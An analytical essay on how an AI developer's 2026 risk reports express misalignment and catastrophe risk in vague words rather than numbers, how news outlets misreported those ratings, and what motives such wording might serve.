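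SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) also reported the rise from "very low" to "low" but wrongly described the category as "smaller hazards", in contrast to catastrophic harms such as biological weapons. In February, Anthropic had defined the threat by its effect on the risk of later catastrophes and considered its potential impact nearly as large as that of the other top threats. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise describes all three threats in the August report as catastrophic. Readers of the SiliconANGLE article would have thought Anthropic had become slightly more worried about something fairly minor.

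The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary on an incident-monitoring site, states that Anthropic would not release Model 2 because of increased concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it had never intended to release. The company might have had several reasons, but the summary presents a cause that Anthropic did not give.

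None of these outlets could report how much the risk had risen, because Anthropic had not published a figure. The headlines would have been the same whether it had risen tenfold or by a tenth. The Next Web noted that most outlets led with the new misalignment rating, and argued that the eleven-month gap in the company's biological-weapons filters was more serious. A changed rating is easier to fit in a headline than a failed safeguard, which takes several paragraphs to explain, so reporters may pay most attention to the rating even though it is the least informative part of a risk report.

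### Why a developer might choose vague words

One possible self-serving motive for vague wording is to limit legal exposure. If a company published a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people and then caused such a disaster, lawyers would quote the figure as proof that it had known the danger. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish companies more severely if the companies had carried out a formal risk analysis. But there seems to be no public evidence that legal concerns influenced Anthropic's choice of words. Anthropic does handle statutory definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents, which could reflect legal caution or a wish to keep its reports readable.

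There is better evidence that deniability is a general motive for using vague words. Bodenberger and Thommes cite several studies in which people preferred to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers. They also cite studies suggesting that vague words help speakers keep their credibility after a mistaken forecast. Experiments by Jenkins and colleagues suggest that this protection may fail when an event described as "unlikely" happens, but speakers could still prefer words because they expect them to help. It is unknown whether anyone at Anthropic had deniability in mind.

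Vague words also leave a developer room to change what a threshold means. Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for automated research, which depends on AI progress doubling in speed. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities rather than researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was constant or slowing. That change took effect a week before the cut-off date of the August report, in which the company concluded that it had not crossed the threshold.

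Anthropic said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", and the timing of the change does not show that the company made it to avoid crossing the threshold. Critics can at least see and argue about the revision, because the policy includes a list of changes. If Anthropic's idea of "low" drifted over the same months, the list would not record it, because there would be no definition to revise. Such drift could happen without an intention to deceive, since different people may write each report.

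The reasons for using words instead of numbers are also partly documented. The best documented is weak evidence, which Anthropic gave in 2025 as its reason for not stating a precise estimate, though the company could still have published a range.

News coverage in 2026 left out important parts of verbal ratings. Axios dropped "very", and SiliconANGLE omitted the reference to catastrophe. A developer might also fear that people will quote a number without its caveats, and a headline such as "AI firm admits 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe" is plausible. But a journalist who copies "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000" at least passes on the size of the risk.

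The strongest reason to avoid numbers is that they might discourage candor if they have serious consequences. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave a similar justification for rewriting its policy, saying that the old version gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force very expensive safeguards or a pause. A fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 could have the same effect. An estimate of 1 in 9,000 would stop the company's work, while one of 1 in 11,000 would not, and nobody outside could prove which was right. Staff might reach the lower estimate without being consciously dishonest.

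This is an argument against automatic penalties based on a company's own estimates, not against publishing those estimates. Anthropic has already removed most such penalties, so it could now give a range without triggering a pause. It has also shown it will publish embarrassing facts. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, thought moderately better of the company after the August report, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all.
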